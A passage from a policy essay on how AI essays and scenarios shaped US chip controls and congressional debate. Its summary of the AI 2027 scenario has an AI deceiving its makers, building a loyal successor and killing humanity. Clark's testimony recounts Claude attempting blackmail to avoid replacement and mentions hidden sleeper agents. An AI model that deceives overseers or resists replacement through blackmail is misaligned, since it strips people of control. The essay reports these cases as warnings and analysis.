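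Feith answered the first point by listing industries that China came to dominate although America never imposed comparable controls on them, such as solar panels, batteries, electric cars and high-speed rail. These examples show that China can build up an industry without being cut off, but not that cutting China off has no effect. He also thought market share in China was the wrong measure of success. A Chinese cloud company with plenty of Nvidia chips could train better models and compete with American companies in the rest of the world.

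Beijing's treatment of the H200 is a bigger problem for Huang, whose plan works only if the Chinese government lets its companies become dependent on Nvidia. In 2026, the government mostly refused. His defenders could reply that Beijing had learned from years of American restrictions not to rely on American suppliers. If so, the opportunity he describes may have existed in 2022 and since disappeared.

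Nvidia's dispute with Anthropic became personal in the spring of 2025. In its submission on the diffusion rule, Anthropic said smugglers had hidden processors in a fake baby bump and packed them with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that American companies should focus on innovation and not "tell tall tales." Those shipments were small, but in March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, one of Nvidia's largest customers, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted chips to China through Malaysia. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang acknowledged in December that some chips had reached China.

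Smuggling on that scale also weakens part of Amodei's argument. He had written that even a $10 billion trade would be hard to hide. Feith cited an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. Those chips would be worth about $13 billion at the price Amodei used when he valued DeepSeek's 50,000 chips at about $1 billion. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and it covers several years. The total is still below the millions of chips Amodei was worried about, but no longer by a wide margin.

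### Sacks and the charge of fear-mongering

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company frightened officials into writing rules that would burden its smaller competitors. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and was thinking mainly of state AI laws.

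Amodei published a reply a week later. He pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also listed policies on which he and the administration agreed. The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups. It does not address whether Anthropic exaggerates the dangers, but Sacks had given no evidence that the company's leaders doubted their own warnings.

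Sacks made a similar accusation about chip controls in January 2026, while the House Foreign Affairs Committee was considering the AI Overwatch Act, a bill to let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. He replied "Correct" to a post on X that claimed "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind the bill and singled out Amodei for hiring some of them. Anthropic does employ former Biden officials and does want such limits, but the bill's sponsor was Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, and most of his Republican colleagues on the committee voted for it.

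### Who cited Amodei

Evidence that lawmakers took their case for chip controls from Amodei's essays is hard to find. Feith, a former senior director for technology at the National Security Council, made almost the same argument about computing power as Amodei to the committee that handles export control law, so his remarks are a useful place to look for that influence.

Feith told the senators that computing power was likely to be "the decisive factor" in the contest with China. He said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap might widen to 17 times by 2027. He also quoted an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He attributed these figures to researchers at two think tanks, the Council on Foreign Relations and the Institute for Progress. His other sources were mostly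 press reports, Epoch AI, and a collection of statements by Chinese executives.

He did not cite Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He mentioned the company only because its Mythos model had shown what AI might do in cyberattacks, so the model influenced his testimony more visibly than Amodei's writing did. He also gave no date for AGI. The dangers he worried about, precise killing in war and governments that can track each of their citizens, do not require AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners.

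Amodei's co-author, Pottinger (2026), testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* on 14 January, the day after Commerce published its H200 rule. He called selling the chips to China a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" its military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The White House's top technology adviser defended the decision to allow the sales. Hours after the hearing, the president announced his chip tariff and left the new policy in place. Pottinger had pressed for a hard line on China since Trump's first term, and would very probably have opposed the sales even if he had never written an article with Amodei.

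In April, Yusuf Mahmood told the House select committee on China that Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* had "predicted the central importance of security" (Mahmood 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He also cited the commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project and the Harris brothers' report. His testimony is better evidence than anything Goldman offers, although he was an outside witness and not an official. He used the essay to argue for larger government offices that study AI, and did not connect it with chips.

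Legislators relied on news about smuggling. Senator Maria Cantwell cited press reports about Alibaba, ByteDance and Megaspeed when she demanded action on chips in November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes*. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened its 3 December hearing by describing a race that America must not lose. He complained about diverted chips and remote access but did not predict what AI would be able to do by any particular date. His Democratic colleague Elizabeth Warren said that she wanted to rein in AI development, but that whatever Americans thought about regulation, nobody she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records both senators' statements.

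Another senator, the Ohio Republican Bernie Moreno, criticised Amodei in a letter to him in October 2026. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno wrote about Amodei's "alarmist approach" to AI ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing and called his comments "panic-inducing".

### Other ways to reach an official

The essays were the most public part of the companies' work in Washington, but perhaps not the most important. Much of Mahmood's testimony rests on documents that the companies wrote for officials or about their own security. In February 2026 OpenAI sent the select committee a memo accusing DeepSeek and others of distilling its models. Eleven days later Anthropic reported that Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Mahmood repeated these figures and proposed a task force against distillation.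 The White House published its own memo on the problem that April.

Unlike an essay, a submission of this kind gives a committee facts that only the company has, and an aide can ask the company to explain them. The aide still has to trust the company's count, because nobody outside Anthropic can check which accounts were fraudulent.

Companies also benefit from hiring former officials, such as Tarun Chhabra at Anthropic, who know which office drafts a rule and whom to call. Companies work through trade associations too, but Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was leaving the Information Technology Industry Council over this issue. By then other companies had accused Anthropic of lobbying the administration to ban open-weight models, which Amodei denied, according to Chen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights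 ban, outlines national security priorities*. Neither the accusation nor the denial is easy to check, because private meetings leave little trace.

Huang had a more direct route to Trump. Lau and colleagues describe his close relationship with the president and the months of lobbying that preceded the H200 decision. Late in 2025 Congress was considering the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Huang met Trump, and the final defence bill left the measure out. The Business Times also reports that Meeks has pointed to a $25 million gift for the White House ballroom, reportedly from Nvidia, which he says came months before the H200 approval. The timing does not prove that the gift bought anything, but Nvidia had ways to reach the president besides argument. Amodei had no relationship with Trump that could compete with Huang's.

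### November 2026

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed that Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. Megaspeed, a Singapore company and one of Nvidia's major customers, already faced allegations of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with her, and resigned on 12 November after a report of a second affair. He has said that he did not believe she was a spy and that he never gave her confidential information. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump lobbied the directors.

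Four days after he resigned, Commerce issued its rule on remote access. Chinese companies had been renting time on Nvidia chips abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia, because the ban on buying chips did not clearly cover renting them. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any datacentre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's unit of chip performance, which works out at about 750 H100s. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

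The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the text of the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. People who wanted stricter controls had complained about the remote-access gap for years, and Biden's officials had tried to close it in January 2025, so the scandal explains the timing of the rule better than the policy itself. Trump still favored chip sales in general. "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," he said that day, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

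Congress then tried to take some of the decisions away from him. Members wanted to attach several bills to the annual defence bill, including the AI Overwatch Act. The Chip Security Act would require chip makers to track where their advanced processors go, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chip-making tools to China and servicing them. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness" after questioning him for hours. Nvidia, which had long resisted such limits, signalled that it might support some of them.

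On 3 December the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Three days earlier, Amodei had again asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and to cut off remote access to datacentres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). By then Commerce had restricted remote access, and the bills to write stricter controls into law had been before Congress for months.

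## AI 2027 and Vice President Vance

Within seven weeks of the release of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer that he had read it. This is the best-documented case of a senior official reading any of these texts, though it is much less clear what he took from it. It is hard to find an official who has said publicly that he or she read Amodei's essays on chips, even though those essays made a specific request and *AI 2027* made none.

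### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Two of his co-authors already had links to Washington. Eli Lifland led the all-time rankings of RAND's forecasting programme, and Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, the lobbying group that criticised Altman's article. Romeo Dean was a Harvard student and former AI policy fellow. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the draft to make it more engaging.

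AI 2027 extrapolates trends in AI. Its first draft began with the months up to mid-2025, then worked out what would follow, one period at a time, until the story reached an ending. That draft was thrown away and the process repeated. The scenario also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of wargame in which players take roles such as the president or the head of an AI company and decide what to do next. More than 100 people commented on it, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical research.

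This method is good at exposing steps that don't follow from one another, but it cannot make a long chain of events likely. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance of all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. AI 2027 acknowledges this and compares the task to predicting the course of a third world war. It defends the attempt by arguing that the American military also games out a war over Taiwan, and that detailed predictions let people check later who was right.

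Kokotajlo had some credibility as a forecaster. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a shorter scenario predicting that the United States would impose sweeping controls on AI chips and that companies would spend $100 million on training a single model. He and his co-authors admit that he also got many things wrong.

The year in the title was the authors' most likely date for AGI, not their median. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028. To see how the two can differ, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%, and the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

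AI 2027 is equally firm that it is a prediction and not advice. Its authors write in a footnote that some people mix the two, hoping a prophecy will fulfil itself. They deny doing so and say they hope the events they describe never happen.

### The plot

The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025, AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable at work. OpenBrain then builds the world's largest datacentres and trains a model called Agent-1 with 200 times the computation used for GPT-4. The company uses Agent-1 and later models to speed up its own research.

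AI 2027 uses a multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's progress on algorithms. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one month as it would have made in three months without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Leading system | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Helps programmers with well-defined tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Matches top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
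| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than the best people | 4 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than the best people | about 50 |

Agent-3 does the work of tens of thousands of excellent programmers, but the multiplier rises only from 3 to 4, because faster coding does not give OpenBrain more chips for experiments. Aschenbrenner had also accounted for scarce chips. The intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* comes with Agent-4, which also has better ideas about what to try.

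In the scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. By then China's government has brought its best AI researchers together under DeepCent, a company that had fallen behind for lack of chips. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage. The theft keeps China close enough that neither government feels able to slow down.

That autumn OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them and planning to design its successor to serve its own aims. Someone leaks their memo to the New York Times. The White House puts officials on a committee that oversees the company, and the committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is about two months behind.

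In the ending called "race", the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 and wins officials' trust by being extremely useful. Agent-5 gets factories and robots by pointing to the danger from China. The American and Chinese systems then make a secret deal under cover of a peace treaty, and the AI kills humanity because people are in its way.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to stop and check. Outside researchers help establish that Agent-4 has been lying, so OpenBrain shuts it down and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. To stay ahead of China in the meantime, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to move most of the computing power of five rival American companies to OpenBrain. The two countries later make a deal, and the vice president wins the 2028 election.

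The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They don't endorse many of the choices in the slowdown ending. In that ending, China has not agreed to stop when America slows down, and OpenBrain can accept the delay only because it has taken over its competitors' chips.

### The interview in Rome

Vance's views on AI policy were public before the scenario came out. In February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that AI promised a new industrial revolution and that excessive regulation could prevent it. More than 60 countries, including China, signed a pledge there to promote responsible AI, but the United States did not (Fortune, 2025).

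On 15 May Ross Douthat, a columnist at the New York Times, published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo about the scenario. His next guest was Vance, who was in Rome for the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV. Their interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), came out on 21 May. Near the end, Douthat mentioned his previous guest's prophecies of doom and asked Vance how likely he thought an AI-driven economic revolution was during the administration, and how much he worried about the technology.

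Vance was fairly relaxed about AI's effect on jobs. He said that bank tellers had survived the cash machine and that truck drivers might get more sleep and higher wages. When Douthat observed that this implied slow change compared with current predictions, Vance agreed that he expected "a relatively slow pace of change". So he expected AI to transform the economy more slowly than AI 2027 predicted.

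Vance was more worried about teenagers who might come to prefer chatbots to other people, and about a world in which "there is no cybersecurity" and no bank account is safe. He then volunteered, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He added that he hadn't listened to the podcast.

Vance did not name *AI 2027* or Kokotajlo, but it is very hard to see what else he could have meant. Without the name, this is a confirmed reading on the five levels of evidence, just short of a citation. The only evidence is his own word, and he mentioned no detail that would show how much he had read. His admission that he had not listened to the podcast makes the claim a little more believable, since someone who wanted to look well informed could have claimed both.

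Douthat then asked whether the American government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and brought up the "arms race component" himself. Vance said he didn't know. "If we take a pause, does the PRC not take a pause," he asked, and do Americans then find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI"? He then said that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI but the Church was, and that he prayed Pope Leo would take up the task.

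### Did the text fail or succeed?

People who follow AI policy drew opposite conclusions from this answer. Some thought *AI 2027* had failed with its most important reader. It warns above all about AI that escapes human control, yet Vance thought of a Chinese victory. These critics blame the story, which they think spends so long on spies and a Chinese competitor that readers take it as a warning about China. They believe a politician who has to choose between pausing and losing to China will never pause.

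Others thought Vance's answer was a remarkable success. American officials had treated new technologies as contests with China for years, so Vance didn't need a scenario to make him think about competing with China. A politician who thought only in those terms would probably have rejected a pause immediately, but Vance admitted he didn't know. He also asked what China would do, which anyone serious about a pause would have to find out.

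The second reading fits Vance's earlier record better, but both overstate the text's influence on an answer that Douthat had largely framed. Douthat had introduced the idea of a pause and the words "arms race" before Vance mentioned either. A politician also risks very little by telling a friendly interviewer that he doesn't know.

If Vance finished *AI 2027*, he read two answers to his own question. In the race ending, officials continue because China might overtake them, and everybody dies. In the slowdown ending, America stops first and relies on its larger stock of chips. He could reasonably have found both implausible, but he did not say so. Someone who read only ordinary newspapers could have given the same answer he did.

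Vance expressed the same concern about China in an interview with the broadcaster Glenn Beck. According to TheBlaze, he said America led in critical hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent by 12 months, "maybe two years". He warned that if China caught up, America might never have an edge in AI again.

### What Vance said and did next

In July 2025 Vance was a guest at a Washington event for the administration's AI Action Plan, despite any doubts the scenario may have given him about the wisdom of racing. Fortune (2025) reports that the hosts and guests discussed the AI race with China, supply chains and giving American workers "superpowers" on a stage decorated with American flags.

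Vance took his most concrete step on AI safety in the spring of 2026. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) relays a CNBC report that he and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of leading AI and cybersecurity companies a week before Anthropic released Mythos. They asked how secure the models were and how to respond to cyberattacks. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* quotes Vance telling the executives, "We all need to work together on this," and says the call was prompted by Mythos's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in security systems.

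Vance had talked about cybersecurity in Rome a year earlier, so the call followed from an existing worry. Some of that worry may have come from *AI 2027*, in which AI systems become formidable hackers, but a real model with that ability is enough to explain the timing of the call.

By September 2026 the heads of some AI companies were asking to slow AI development, but Vance rejected the idea. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". He also told them not to build a Frankenstein and then ask for rules to control it, according to *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (Times of Oman, 2026).

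He explained his position in more detail after a White House meeting with technology executives at the end of the month. IANS's *Vance warns AI firms against liability shield* quotes him as saying the robot takeover many Americans feared was "just not gonna happen". He named hacking as one of the clearest risks. He wanted courts to hold AI companies responsible for harm under existing product liability law, and opposed giving them anything like Section 230, which protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. He doubted a new agency would help, because he thought most bureaucrats know far less than the people building the products.

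"I don't think anybody regulates well in the middle of a panic," Vance said, and mentioned Covid. He made the same comparison on NBC News, where he accepted that AI carried real risks but suggested that the response might be out of proportion to them, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). Vance used the pandemic as a reason to hold back, whereas Aschenbrenner had used it to predict that a slow government would suddenly act on a huge scale.

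Vance did allow for one kind of pause, telling the companies, "If you're building a terrible, terrible thing, then stop and build something good." A single company could do that without a law or treaty. An agreement among several companies would be harder to reconcile with his warning, in the same remarks, that the four or five biggest must compete and not form "a sort of unified cartel".

None of the objections IANS attributes to Vance concerns China. In Rome he had doubted that America could risk stopping while China continued, but now he talked about monopoly, panic and ignorant officials. The change counts against the idea that *AI 2027* lastingly convinced him that a race with China was the main reason not to slow down, though he may have chosen arguments that suited a dispute with American companies.

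Vance's moral unease about AI outlasted any trace of the scenario. In 2026 he told graduates of the Air Force Academy that people, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. In an interview with a Christian podcaster, he spoke of "spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, mentioned a funeral people held for a retired model, and said asking AI for marriage advice was "kind of satanic". Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* contrasts these remarks with the administration's enthusiasm for deregulation and datacentres. The remarks sound much like what he told Douthat about lonely teenagers.

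Such concerns are difficult to turn into policy. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear what the government would do about workers who lose their jobs to AI, and quoted a Stanford law professor who said that no country seemed to have a well-developed plan.

On 1 December Vance told students in Alabama that superintelligence "will be just fine", as long as people remember that "man must be in control of the robots". The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* reports that he spent much of this part of the speech on censorship. *AI 2027* casts doubt on whether Vance's condition will be met. In both of its endings, the AI system Agent-4 is already deceiving its makers before any politician has to decide what to do about it.

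### Other readers, and two who disagreed

The evidence about other officials is much weaker. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, recommended the scenario on its website. He holds no government office, but he chairs the International AI Safety Report, which many governments support, so officials who work on AI are likely to know his opinions. Kokotajlo has also testified to the Senate, so some senators have heard the argument from him directly, though they may not have read his work.

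In August 2025, three months after Vance's interview, two White House AI advisers rejected the idea that AGI was imminent. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a great leap. David Sacks wrote on X that the "doomer" story had been wrong. He argued that it had the leading model improving itself and leaving the others far behind, whereas the best models were close together and kept overtaking one another. Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved.

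GPT-5 was a poor test of *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo and colleagues had not predicted a leap for 2025. They expected that summer's agents to bungle tasks in amusing ways, and the rapid take-off to come in 2027. Sacks's point about competition was stronger, since a company whose rivals keep overtaking it does not have the lead of three to nine months that OpenBrain has in the scenario. But several companies in a close race could all automate their research at about the same time. Krishnan's claim was too strong, because one disappointing release is weak evidence of what will happen two years later.

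Their comments also complicate Scott Aaronson's fear that people such as Sacks would use warnings about AGI to justify going faster. Sacks wanted fast development anyway, and he argued for it by denying that AGI was near. Vance and the White House advisers supported much the same policy, although he had read the best-known scenario of an intelligence explosion and they publicly dismissed the idea.

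### How the forecast has moved

Some of the scenario's early predictions were specific enough to check. AI 2027 predicted that in mid-2025 AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks on which a skilled person scores about 70%. The best score in early August was around 60%. The scenario also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and the best systems had reached about 75% that June. Both predictions were too high, but much closer than a sceptic would have expected, since OpenAI's Operator had scored only 38% on OSWorld at the start of the year.

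In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They concluded that progress on the measures they could quantify had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most of their other predictions were on track. At that pace, the 30 months between publication and the committee's vote in autumn 2027 would become about 46, moving the vote to early 2029. This estimate is rough because the scenario depends on progress speeding up, so a small early delay could lead to a larger one later.

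The authors had already pushed their forecasts back. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a Guardian article of January 2026, reports that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, told the Guardian that many people had moved their dates back over the previous year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. He thought AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like *AI 2027* to happen, and that the inertia of the real world would delay any complete change in society. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, had dismissed the scenario as fiction.

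Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved forward again. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that, at the end of November, Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, who debated him, put the chance at around 20% and did not expect full automation until about 2040. Patel adds that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. A probability above 50% for the period before 2029 does not by itself imply the 2027 date, and an official who repeated only the year would make the mistake that the authors added a note to prevent.

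Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both thought that if a safe path to superintelligence required a global treaty, America should stop antagonising China. Vance had asked in Rome whether China would pause, and the answer would depend partly on how Washington treated China in the meantime.

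## Short timelines in House hearings

The only evidence that Vance read *AI 2027* is one remark in an interview. Congressional hearings leave a fuller record because they are transcribed. On 25 June 2025, five weeks after the Vance interview came out, the House select committee on competition with China held a 100-minute hearing on AI. *Situational Awareness* had been out for a year and *AI 2027* for nearly three months, so members and their staff had had time to read both.

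Most of the discussion at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP was about beating China, but members also asked about AGI, superintelligence and AI that builds its own successors. The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that 14 members spoke. They questioned Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank. Beall had worked on AI at the Pentagon and co-founded Gladstone AI, the Harris brothers' company.

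### Clark's date

Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, told the committee that America could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough unless the technology was also safe. He described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and said he believed it "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027", but gave no evidence for the date.

Clark was less cautious when members questioned him. He told Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, that extremely powerful systems "are going to be built in the coming 18 months or so". Later he spoke of "single-digit years", and suggested that Congress should be ready to discuss the effects on society in three or four years. Nobody asked how sure he was or what he based the forecast on.

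An addendum to Clark's written statement described a test in which Anthropic asked several models to speed up the training of another AI model. DeepSeek's latest version of R1 achieved a median speed-up of 8.5%, Claude Opus 4 achieved 200%, and an experienced human engineer achieved 400%. The test covered one narrow task, and Anthropic ran it itself, but it bears directly on whether AI can help to improve AI. When a member did ask about automated AI research, Clark did not mention these results.

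Clark talked instead about an experiment in which Claude learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to blackmail the executive. Clark said no one would want such a system to design its own successor.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that safety work would slow America down. Clark disagreed, saying that car makers had sold more cars by adding airbags and seat belts. But when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether high-risk uses of AI should face mandatory outside checks, Clark said the question showed how hard it was to weigh safety against speed. He thought it was too early to decide and wanted experts to design the tests first, ideally within a year. By his own timeline, Congress would then have had about six months to write a law before powerful AI arrived. In June 2026, a year after the hearing, Amodei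 asked for mandatory outside testing.

### Beall's two races

Beall told the committee that America was in two races, one with China for economic and military advantage and another towards superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of a superintelligent system no matter who built it.

Beall recommended that Congress "protect, promote, and prepare". Protecting meant keeping American technology from the Chinese army, and promoting meant deregulating and selling American AI abroad. Preparing meant setting up a classified programme to test whether AI systems could escape control, and holding a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. In his written statement, he compared such a dialogue to the superpowers stepping back from nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis (Beall, 2025).

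The same companies compete in both races, with the same chips and models, so deregulating to win the first would probably also speed up the second. Beall didn't explain how to avoid this.

Beall told the committee that nobody knew when AGI would arrive, but that "what people now call the San Francisco consensus" expected it sooner than anyone was prepared for. Eric Schmidt had used the phrase "San Francisco consensus" in talks that spring. Beall had been bolder a few weeks earlier, in a 31 May talk titled *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025). He warned then that there might be only three years to act and that the government might have to nationalise the technology. He did not repeat either point to the committee. He also told the May audience that every leader of a top American AI company had publicly said that losing control was a danger.

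### What the members said

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip of the last humans fighting a rogue AI army. He defined AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention. He said China was making an all-out push to dominate it, but gave no source. He said neither country should release AI until people knew it was safe, and announced he was working on a bill called the AGI Safety Act.

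Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that America should pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", and that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. The U.S.-China commission had made a similar recommendation seven months earlier. Clark told Torres that the Manhattan Project comparison was partly wrong, because private companies had created the technology, but that America should likewise keep the key resources at home. Torres then spent most of his remaining time defending tax credits for clean energy, which most Democrats already supported and which a budget bill before Congress would largely repeal. He used the race to superintelligence as a new argument for the credits, pointing out that China had added eight times as much generating capacity as America in 2024.

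Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, gave the clearest description of an intelligence explosion, though he didn't use the term. He said AI systems would soon do their own research and write their own rules, sometimes in ways that people could not control. He asked how America could benefit from this without letting China do the same, and what red line China must not cross. Beall placed that line at the point where an AGI-level system could build its own successors. Moran agreed, then said that America had to win the race. The danger Beall described would exist in any country, including the United States, though Moran had asked about a limit for China.

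Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest to challenging the premise of the hearing. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order". If that happened, staying ahead of China would not keep Americans safe. Her five minutes had run out, so she asked for written answers. The written answers Clark submitted that September do not include a reply to her question.

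Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like a Geneva convention for the most extreme uses of AI. Beall suggested that it cover nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and superintelligence. The five-minute limit also cut off this exchange, as Beall was explaining that a superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above snails.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry about the blackmail experiment. Clark said no, because American companies publish such findings, but added that a hidden "sleeper agent" in a model was very hard to detect. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. He also asked Mahnken what mistakes Congress might make in "the AGI world". Mahnken named leaving everything to the free market and regulating too much.

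No member gave a date for AGI or disputed Clark's.

### Counting the references

In 14 passages of the transcript, someone mentions AGI or superintelligence, describes AI that does its own research, or says how soon very powerful AI will come. Everything one person said in an opening statement, or during one member's questions, counts as one passage.

| Type of reference | Members | Witnesses | Total |
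|---|---|---|---|
| Names one of the essays or scenarios | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Borrows a distinctive phrase from one | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses an idea that could have come from anywhere | 5 | 6 | 11 |

All three instances of borrowed wording are the phrase "country of geniuses", which Amodei had used in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Clark, who works with Amodei, said it twice. Beall said it once and credited "my friend Jack", so he may have been repeating what he had heard that morning. Borrowed wording is the fourth level of evidence, but these instances don't show that the essay influenced any official.

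Members had plenty of other sources for their ideas. Krishnamoorthi used a film and a news report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Torres could have taken the Manhattan Project comparison from the commission, from Aschenbrenner, or from the energy secretary, who had been using it that spring. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* quoted Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, who called AI the Manhattan Project of his generation without mentioning AGI.

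A member who had read *AI 2027* might not have mentioned it in five minutes of questions. But members did name other things they had read or written. Torres cited a Politico analysis, Moulton quoted his own Boston Globe article, and Dunn had learned of the blackmail experiment from Clark's newsletter. Some members also knew Clark personally. Dunn greeted him with "good to see you again", and Krishnamoorthi recalled a meeting at which Clark had described showing Claude his diary. Clark could have explained short timelines to them in person, without their reading any essay.

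Tokuda mentioned Amodei by name when discussing his idea of a "token tax" on AI companies' revenue. He had suggested it in a May 2025 interview with Axios, where he also warned that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. She remembered the unemployment figure as the share of white-collar jobs that would disappear. In September another member, Eli Crane of Arizona, recalled an article in which one of the "AI titans" had predicted the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. These lawmakers seem to have remembered Amodei's forecast about jobs better than his forecast about AGI, probably because their constituents were already asking about work.

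### Toner and Hammond

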